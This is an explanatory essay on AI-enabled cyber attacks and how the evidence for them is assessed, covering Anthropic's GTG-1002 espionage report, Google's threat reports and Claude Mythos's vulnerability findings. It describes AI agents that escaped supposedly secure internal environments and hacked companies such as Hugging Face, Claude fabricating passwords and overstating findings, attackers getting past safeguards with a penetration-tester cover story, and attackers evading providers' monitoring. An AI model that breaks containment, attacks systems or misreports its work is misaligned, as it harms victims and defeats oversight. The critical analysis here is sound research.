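# AI-enabled cyber attacks as a public concern: how the threat is assessed and communicated

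## What counts as an AI-enabled attack, and what counts as evidence of one

An AI-enabled cyber attack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI system does part of the work, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, composing a deceptive email, or deciding what to do next once inside. Attackers have automated parts of their work for decades. In the 2020s, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at reading and writing computer code. They then began to work as agents, which run programs, check the results and choose the next step with little or no human help. Programmers use these abilities to build and repair software, and attackers can use them to break into it. By 2026, governments, AI companies and security firms were warning the public about this risk. They also produced most of the evidence for it, so it matters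 what each kind of evidence can support.

### The basic terms

A dental practice might take online bookings through a program bought from a software company that supplies several thousand others. If the program checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the record on the screen belongs to that visitor, a patient who changes one number in the page's address sees a stranger's file. Security specialists call such a mistake a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An *exploit* is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this example, it could be a short program that steps through all the numbers and copies every file.

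A flaw is a *zero-day* while the software company does not know about it or has not yet had time to fix it. The fix is called a *patch*, and it protects only the practices that install it. A practice that puts off the update for a month may be worse off than before the patch was released, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what the company changed. Announcing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers, so honest researchers customarily follow *coordinated disclosure*, telling the company privately and publishing only after there has been time for a fix. A published flaw normally gets an entry in a public catalogue called CVE, and most counts of vulnerabilities are counts of CVE entries.

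Exploiting a software flaw is usually one step of several in an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how attackers usually look for targets and weaknesses, prepare their tools and break in, then keep their access while they steal data or destroy systems. Many intrusions need no software flaw, since a stolen password or a convincing email is enough. An AI system can help greatly at one stage and be useless at another, so "AI was involved" can mean anything from better spelling in an email to running the whole operation.

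### Three meanings of "AI attack"

"AI-enabled attack" most often means an attack that people carry out with AI's help. For instance, Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools to criminals who could not have built them.

An AI-enabled attack can also be one that an AI agent carries out without being told to. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One victim, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

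"AI-enabled attack" can also mean an attack on an AI system, such as hiding instructions in a web page the system will read or corrupting the data it relies on.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of risks to critical infrastructure, that security researchers have tended to sort attacks into those that use AI and those that target it. That scheme assumes a human attacker and has no obvious place for the Hugging Face case. Whether the attacker is a human or an AI agent also affects the evidence. When an agent attacks on its own, its developer usually holds the logs and nobody doubts that AI did it, but people still don't know why it happened or how often it will happen. When a criminal uses AI, outsiders may never learn what the AI contributed.

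The cases below concern people who use AI to carry out attacks and AI agents that attack without being told to. Attacks on AI systems are relevant here mainly when they contribute to either of these, for example when intruders break into a tool for building AI agents and collect passwords for commercial models.

### From capability to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from a model with offensive capability, through an attack, to consequences such as damaged infrastructure. The capability itself "may or may not lead to harm", since defenders can use it as well. When judging evidence, it helps to divide the path into four steps: a model has the *capability*, someone with bad intentions gets *access* to it, they *use* it on a real target, and the attack does *harm* there.

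Access is the easiest of these to overlook. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, close accounts or limit access to chosen customers. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do none of this and cannot see how people use the model.

In a count by VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, attackers were known to have exploited few of the flaws found with AI. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, merged two lists of flaws whose finders credited AI with the discovery, and counted 1,061. This is good evidence that AI can find flaws. Only 14 of them, or 1.3%, were in the firm's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which is about the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

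So a thousand discoveries did not mean anything near a thousand break-ins, but the count of 14 is weak evidence too. Evidence of exploitation arrives late. Among flaws that entered the catalogue in that half-year, the median delay after publication was 80 days, so many of the 1,061 had barely had time to appear there. The lists also contain only what honest people reported. If a criminal found a flaw with AI and kept it secret, it would reach the catalogue, if it ever did, without the label "found by AI". And 23% of the newly exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day of publication, which is roughly what "zero-day" covers. The count does not show how many of those attacks involved AI, or whether the people who exploited the 14 used AI themselves.

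Garrity judges the impact so far "real but modest", which seems fair for the first half of 2026 but may not hold for the autumn. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, describe so many serious flaws and incidents involving AI in October that some specialists named the month "Black October".

The amount of harm depends on several quantities that no capability test measures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led from the research organisation SaferAI, build their estimates for each type of attack from four factors. In the simplest form these multiply:

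expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $200,000 of damage, so the groups cause 50 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. An AI system could double both totals by doubling the chance of success, or by drawing in another 100 such groups without making anyone more skilful. The increase over what attackers manage with the tools they already have is called *uplift*. A laboratory score bears most directly on only one of the four factors, so Murray and colleagues call capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk.

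To fill the gap, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to judge how AI at various benchmark scores would change each factor in one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. They also disagreed more about how much AI would help attackers as the benchmark tasks got harder. To produce estimates at scale, the team had language models play the part of experts. In the resulting risk models, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of nine scenarios, though the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

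An AI agent's poor score on a hacking test does not guarantee safety, because attempts can be cheap. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the shortage of skilled people has long protected most of the world's software, because tailored attacks took so much expert time that attackers saved them for rich targets. If each attempt costs a dollar and a success brings in $300, an agent that fails 99 times in 100 still makes a profit, so even a small target such as a dental practice becomes worth attacking. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not establish how many attackers have acted on them.

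### Who produces the evidence

Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the chain, and almost everyone who produces it has something to gain.

| Kind of evidence | Usual producers | What it bears on | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | AI companies, government institutes, universities | Capability | Companies sell the models they test, and gain from seeming both powerful and careful; institutes need to show that they are useful |
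| Threat reports (accounts of attackers' activity that the producer has observed) | AI companies, security firms, government agencies | Use | Firms sell protection and choose which cases to publish |
| Incident counts | Security firms, insurers, police, statistical offices | Use and harm | Firms and insurers sell to worried customers; agencies compete for budgets |
| Expert judgement | Intelligence agencies, company heads, researchers | Any link, including future ones | Speakers may want funds, rules, customers or attention |
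| Opinion polls | Polling firms and their clients | What people fear, not what attackers do | The client often chooses the questions |

The people best placed to see an attack often sell protection from it. That interest does not make their claims false, but it is useful to ask what a claim rests on and whether anyone else could check it. A good example is Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026), a threat report from the company's intelligence group. In it, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with the help of AI. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google told the software's maker privately and thinks it may have stopped the plan.

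The case for AI's involvement rests on the exploit itself. Its code contained tutorial-style comments, an invented severity score and textbook formatting, all typical of a language model. Google expressed "high confidence" that AI was involved, though it did not think its own model, Gemini, was responsible. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. For the latter, Google points to the type of flaw, a contradiction in the program's logic that language models spot more readily than older tools do. But a skilled person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the exploit. Google identified neither the criminals nor the software, so outsiders can hardly settle the question.

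The commercial side was more obvious in November. On the 16th, Google published a new threat report and a promotional post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and presented the company's own AI defence product.

A more basic problem with incident counts is deciding what to count. VulnCheck's researchers also review exploits posted online. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake exploits written by AI are now common whenever a flaw makes news, and that the most frequent reason for rejecting a posting is that it contains no exploit code at all. By mid-August 2026 the researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, already 87% of the previous year's total, but with so many fakes that volume may not reflect a surge in attack tools.

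Expert judgement extends furthest into the future and is the hardest kind of evidence to check. In June 2026 officials of the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking (Reuters, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). The agencies expected AI to outpace existing security practice within months (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026). They may well have secret evidence, which the public has to take on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 signatories of an open letter with a similar message (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). The two companies know their own models best, but they also have a commercial interest in them.

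### What is known about attackers' use of AI

Headlines tend to merge the claim that attackers use AI with the claim that AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations, but they consider the second claim uncertain. Groups linked to states have used AI to analyse published vulnerabilities, avoid detection and write code for hacking tools. Up to early 2026, AI had mostly sped up or enlarged familiar kinds of attack.

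Their confidence varies with the type of crime. They think AI "very likely" contributed to the recent rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away) and deepfakes, because the task is well within its abilities and several sources describe attackers using it. Theft of data and passwords also rose. They judge AI's contribution to that rise to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some of the culprits would probably not have attacked without it. AI also seems to have played a part in the development of attack tools, but they could not tell whether it had enabled attackers to do more than their own skills allowed.

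One of their findings was soon out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack alone from start to finish, and that systems still lost track of long operations. The Hugging Face attack came five months later. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to "autonomous multi-agent frameworks", groups of agents that work together.

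It is hard to establish that an attacker used AI. Evidence that attackers have adopted it comes mostly from incident records and threat reports, and either could increase for other reasons, such as defenders getting better at noticing attacks. A stolen file looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code that took it. The company whose model the attacker used has the best evidence, because it can read the requests. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no such record. Known cases therefore disproportionately involve commercial models whose developers look for abuse and publish what they find.

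Working out *who* carried out an attack is a separate, older problem. Investigators compare the attackers' code, servers and habits with those seen in earlier attacks, and look for clues in language and politics. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) estimates that one well-supported attribution takes weeks of work, partly because attackers plant false clues and borrow each other's tools. AI agents might shorten that work by gathering and cross-checking the evidence, but attackers' use of agents might also undermine it. Investigators rely on *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces of an attack that defenders publish so that others can search their own systems for them. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) warns that if many hacking groups adopt agents with the same abilities, their traces may start to look alike.

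## The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Its 13-page threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes what the company believed was the first documented cyber attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Anthropic also published a shorter web page for general readers under the same title. Both rely on records that only Anthropic holds, and security researchers soon questioned how much of the account others could verify.

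### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers had already been at work for some time, and their sustained activity led to their detection. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign, closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They labelled the group GTG-1002. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it, but neither the report nor the web page explains the grounds for that judgement, which is a large omission given how much work a sound attribution takes.

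The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and named no victims. Most of the attempts therefore failed, or Anthropic could not confirm that they succeeded.

The attackers built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands. The program divided each attack into small jobs, passed these to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Many such jobs look innocent on their own. The operators also posed as employees of a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, which was a plausible cover because real testers make similar requests.

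Anthropic divides the campaign into stages, with the work split roughly as follows.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and set up the cover story |
| Looking for ways in | Examined several targets at once and listed possible weaknesses | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
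| Going deeper | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

### The figure of 80 to 90%

Anthropic attributed 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of the operation, to Claude and put human involvement at 10 to 20% of total effort. It said it based these figures on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it showed no calculation.

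There is good evidence that the operation ran for long stretches with nobody directing each step. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human could do by hand. It also took in a great deal of data and produced little text, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files and not explaining things to a reader. This evidence is less useful for estimating what percentage of the work Claude did. Ordinary scanning software also works faster than any person, so speed is weak evidence of how many choices Claude made.

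Anthropic also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, which is broadly in line with Anthropic's estimate. But neither example includes the work of building the attackers' program, and Anthropic does not say whether its overall estimate does.

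Anthropic estimates that a person had to make a decision at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. These decisions were few compared with the thousands of automated steps, but without them the attackers would have entered no network and taken no data. The phrase "largely without human intervention" is therefore misleading about how much control people had, though it fairly describes the labour. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that some specialists doubted the autonomy was as dramatic as Anthropic made it sound.

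The claim also became broader as it was repeated. The full report gave the figure as 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", but the web page gave it as 80 to 90% "of the campaign", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* put the number in its headline. The web page also initially gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

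Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, or "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public information. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators also cannot rely on a model's records alone to establish which organisations the attackers entered if the model reports break-ins that never happened. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions but does not explain how.

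### The objections

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Without them, defenders could not tell whether they had also been victims, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

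Technical indicators would also have let outsiders check Anthropic's account. According to SC Media, security specialists usually look for such indicators, third-party confirmation and government statements when a claim is this large, though victims and governments can take a long time to speak. PC Gamer reported that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs. Anthropic had reasons to withhold some of this evidence, since logs could expose victims or help other attackers copy the method. The addresses of the attackers' computers are less sensitive and are routinely published.

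Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" for which detection already existed, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had also written in its original report that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools of the kind that professional testers use, and that the custom work went into connecting these to Claude. Beaumont took this to mean that a network with decent defences had nothing new to fear, while Anthropic concluded that if common tools and a commercial model were enough, many other groups could soon do the same.

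Both views can be right. Beaumont's objection is a good answer to anyone who took the campaign as proof that AI had produced new ways to break in. It is a weaker answer to the worry about cost, because old methods become more dangerous when an attacker can use them on 30 organisations at once with a few minutes of human attention for each step. Anthropic did not say how much cheaper the campaign was.

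Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to security teams. Its report ended by advising them to experiment with AI for defence, and it justified continuing to develop models that can be misused this way by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Describing Claude as doing the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" advertises the product. But the company disclosed that the attackers had got past its safeguards with a cover story and that Claude had invented results, both of which reflect badly on it. The commercial motive is a reason to discount the report's adjectives and the claim that the campaign was a "first" more than the basic facts, which would be risky to fabricate after notifying the victims and the authorities.

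### What Anthropic published afterwards

Anthropic had partly answered this criticism in its original report. It said that it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate", so some defenders may have received technical details in private. Later publications included a fuller answer.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study from June, compared GTG-1002 with other attackers who used Claude. They classified the attackers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, against 16 for the median account in the study, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk had used more than 30. This finding largely supports Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques. Guru and colleagues argue that the group differed from the others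 in how it chained the techniques together, with Claude choosing the next step during the operation. They also gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. But Anthropic designed the score, and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so the score reflects the company's own view of the case and cannot confirm it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, does include indicators of compromise for several newer cases, such as network addresses that attackers used. In one of these cases, a Russian espionage group had broken into suppliers of hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach travellers with links to Ukraine. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Two companies that observe attacks from different positions had described overlapping activity, which is a reason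 to take Anthropic's investigators seriously, although it is not direct evidence about GTG-1002. It is also the sort of support that critics had found missing from the 2025 report.

### Have such campaigns become common?

Other companies' threat reports from the first months of 2026 suggest that attackers had not handed whole campaigns over to AI. In February Google described attackers using AI mainly to save time on research, deceptive messages and malicious software. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), published in April, stated more directly that a person was typically still involved and that fully autonomous AI was not running campaigns.

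In May Google wrote of AI use on an "industrial scale", but it also found that attackers, like other users, most often used language models to look things up and solve technical problems. The same report described a method close to the one used in the 2025 campaign. A group with suspected links to China had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company, with one tool keeping a running memory of the target and another checking possible flaws.

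Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move between systems inside a victim's network, which was a central part of the GTG-1002 campaign. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for all attackers who use Claude, or for attackers in general.

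By September Anthropic was reporting that the way of working it had documented in November 2025 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Its examples extend beyond governments with large budgets. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted around fifty organisations had at least two undergraduates among its operators. In one criminal operation against corporate accounts, AI agents did nearly all the work in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and reviewed the agents' results, much as in 2025.

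A handful of cases is enough to make a claim about "every class" of attacker true. Anthropic says the cases it published are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Google took a similar tone at the time. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reported that advanced attackers were "starting to" build agents into their operations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that one group had used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Its headline quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who was stating a working assumption about AI use of any kind, including the most trivial.

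In November 2026, Google also announced a first, an attack that its analysts believe was the first that AI ran with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google's researchers called exploit_agent. It watches widely used programs for new patches, works out what each patch fixed, then writes an exploit and automatically uses it against those who have not yet updated. If the analysts are right, the approvals that GTG-1002's operators gave at each stage in 2025 had become optional within about a year.

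The evidence is of a better kind than in the Anthropic case, because Google found the server that held the tool, along with data stolen from victims. But Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits did not work. A person also had to set the system up. Researchers linked it to Russian speakers partly through a note in one of its files with instructions on where to enter the access keys. The break-ins also depended on old weaknesses, since Hultquist said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unpatched flaws, only much faster and in greater numbers.

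Ready-made tools are probably the best sign that the method is spreading. GTG-1002 had to build its own program in 2025. A year later anyone could download one, and Google saw two such frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that agents directed by Cairn exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in.

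By late 2026, campaigns like the one Anthropic described were no longer exceptional among the cases that large AI companies published. Threat reports are poorly suited to showing whether such campaigns were common among attacks in general, because their publishers select cases for being new or alarming and rarely say how many ordinary ones they left out. Estimating AI's share of all attacks requires other data, such as incident counts and insurance claims.

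### What a provider can see

Anthropic could read the attackers' requests, so it could see which organisations GTG-1002 considered, including those it failed to break into, and when a person stepped in. It could see that Claude had invented passwords, which would have left at most a few failed logins in a victim's records. Anthropic can also catch people while they are still preparing an attack, before there is a victim. Threat reports from AI companies are therefore useful despite their faults.

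It is much harder for the company to know what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the use of Claude, but added that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across other leading models. That was a guess, though Google's later findings seem to support it. Google can see more because it runs its own model, Gemini, and also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins on victims' systems. This let Google examine an exploit in May that it believed attackers had made with another company's AI.

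Attackers have also learned to hide from the companies whose models they use. The French-speaking activist used only stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. SiliconANGLE reported that another attacker avoided AI companies' monitoring of their commercial services by running its prompts inside cloud accounts it had broken into.

Open-weight models remain the largest gap in monitoring. Exploit_agent combined commercial models with others that its operators hosted locally, so a commercial provider would have seen at most part of what it did. Google learned about the rest because the operators had left their server exposed to the internet, a mistake that a more careful group might not make.

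## Claude Mythos Preview: a company's claims about finding software flaws

In April 2026, five months after its espionage report, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to put on general sale. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software and could build working exploits for some of them. This claim concerned the model's capability, the first step on the path to harm, and not anything an attacker had done. Outsiders again had trouble checking it, this time because most of the flaws had not been fixed and describing them would have helped attackers.

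### The leak and the announcement

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about the model. The company's publishing system made files public by default, and Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error". In the draft, the company described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

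The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #162*, found it ironic that a basic configuration mistake had revealed a model meant to help defenders prevent such mistakes. Wildeford also noticed that, according to the draft, Anthropic had another reason to delay any general release. The model was very expensive to run, and the company wanted to make it more efficient first.

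Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, to find and repair flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing, and had no plans to release it more widely. In the system card, a long document about the model's tests and risks, Anthropic said it restricted access because of the model's improved hacking ability. That may well have been the main reason, but cost was also an obstacle to wider release, so the decision to withhold the model is weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

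### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published the details the same day in a technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote that the model could find and then exploit zero-days in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. They also claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and the team attributed its skill to general progress in coding and reasoning.

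The claim about operating systems and browsers combines two abilities, finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it. Building the exploit can be much harder, because modern software has many defenses. Operating systems randomize the locations of data in memory, and browsers run each web page inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with few privileges. An attacker may need one flaw to learn where the data is, another to change it and a third to leave the sandbox. Many flaws are useless to an attacker. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The larger advance it now claimed was in exploitation.

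To search for flaws, the team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies of the model then worked on different files, running the program to test their suspicions, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

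### The claims against Anthropic's own report

Carlini and colleagues were fairly open about where the model failed. Their examples show how often it found a flaw but could not use it to break in.

| Software | What the model found | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | A 27-year-old flaw | Crash a machine from a distance, but not take it over |
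| FFmpeg, which handles video | A 16-year-old flaw | Crash the program; Anthropic thought a useful exploit would be hard to build |
| An unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart | A flaw that lets one customer's system corrupt the host's memory | No working exploit |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | A 17-year-old flaw | Take full control of a server over the internet |
| Linux, attacked over a network | Several flaws | No working exploit, after several thousand scans |
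| Linux, attacked from an ordinary user's account | Several flaws, used in combination | Take full control of the machine, in nearly a dozen examples |
| Major web browsers | Flaws in all of them | Working exploits, with no details published |

Later in the report, Carlini and colleagues repeat the browser claim in full but write of exploits in "most other major operating systems" besides those they discuss. Newspapers carried the broader claim of "every" major operating system.

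The FreeBSD exploit is the best public example of a complete attack, but it was comparatively easy because the defences that normally stop this kind of exploit did not apply to that part of the program. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos needed none after the first request. Anthropic said it could discuss only the simplest exploits because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

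For some of the rest, Anthropic published *hashes*, short strings of characters computed from a document. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone can then recompute the string and confirm that the company had the file in April. This is a sensible way to make a claim checkable later without helping attackers now, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the file, which could be empty.

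The "thousands" of serious flaws are an estimate. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues then calculated how many serious flaws there would be if the remaining reports were equally reliable. But they sent the most severe-looking reports for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample. By September, according to Garrity, the people who maintain the software rated about 60% of the flaws as highly severe, while the model had given that rating to about 90%.

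The report has better evidence on flaws that were already public. The team gave Mythos a list of 100 Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Exploits built this quickly leave organisations less time to install a patch.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the larger figure is closer to the cost of finding the flaw. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings.

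### The Firefox test

The most widely repeated number comes from a test on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then used version 147 to test how well models could exploit flaws that had already been found. Each model received crashes in 50 categories and made five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. Full success meant running code of the attacker's choice, which the model proved by copying a secret file. A crash that the model could partly control earned half a point.

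The system card shows the results as charts. The web page *Firefox 147*, by hugobowne, gives the figures behind them:

| Model | Full code execution | Full or partial success | Full code execution without the top two bugs | Full or partial success without the top two bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

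The 72.4% is 181 of the 250 attempts. Anthropic noticed that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from, so it ran the test again without them. Mythos then achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of attempts, or about 11 in 250. It still gained partial control, which falls short of a break-in, in 85.2%.

Given a set of flaws, Mythos almost always identified the two most useful ones and usually exploited them. This does not mean that it can exploit 72% of Firefox's flaws, but the ability is still valuable to an attacker, who needs only one working exploit. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and succeeded twice in 250 attempts.

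The test also left out Firefox's process sandbox and other outer defences. The models attacked the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, inside a program that imitated the rest of the browser. An attacker who achieved the same result against the real Firefox would still be confined by the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues mention the omission only in a footnote. Because the sandbox was missing, Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, called the result more a proof of concept than an immediate threat.

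Marcus is right about the Firefox figure. But Anthropic also claimed that Mythos had combined four flaws in one browser and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. That claim rested on unpublished exploits, so the fact that the Firefox test did not use a sandbox does not count against it. Anthropic's researchers helped the model turn some of its browser exploits into complete attacks.

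The caveats were easily lost when others retold the result. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary for a general audience, said that Opus turned a Firefox bug into a way "to accomplish something really bad" 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos. The passage did not mention the two bugs or the missing sandbox.

### Could small models do the same?

Within days of the announcement, the security firm AISLE appeared to show that much cheaper models could do what Mythos had done. AISLE has its own AI system for finding flaws and is run by Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic researcher. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the FreeBSD flaw to eight inexpensive models, and all of them recognised it. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). Not all eight are small open models, although people often describe them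 that way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is not open-weight, and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

The models saw only the one function, or short section of code, that contained the flaw. Fort's team also told them what the function was for and that one crucial value came from the network, where an attacker could control it. A Hacker News commenter compared the prompt with the original function and found that the team had removed about half of its 60 or so lines. Fort acknowledged that the test did not show that the models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He argued that once a good system has narrowed the search, cheap models can do much of the remaining analysis.

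The same models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight identified the whole problem from the isolated code, and another described the code as "robust".

A reader then asked whether the models could tell when someone had repaired the FreeBSD flaw. Fort ran six of them on the flawed code and the repaired code, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A model that called everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight in the original test.

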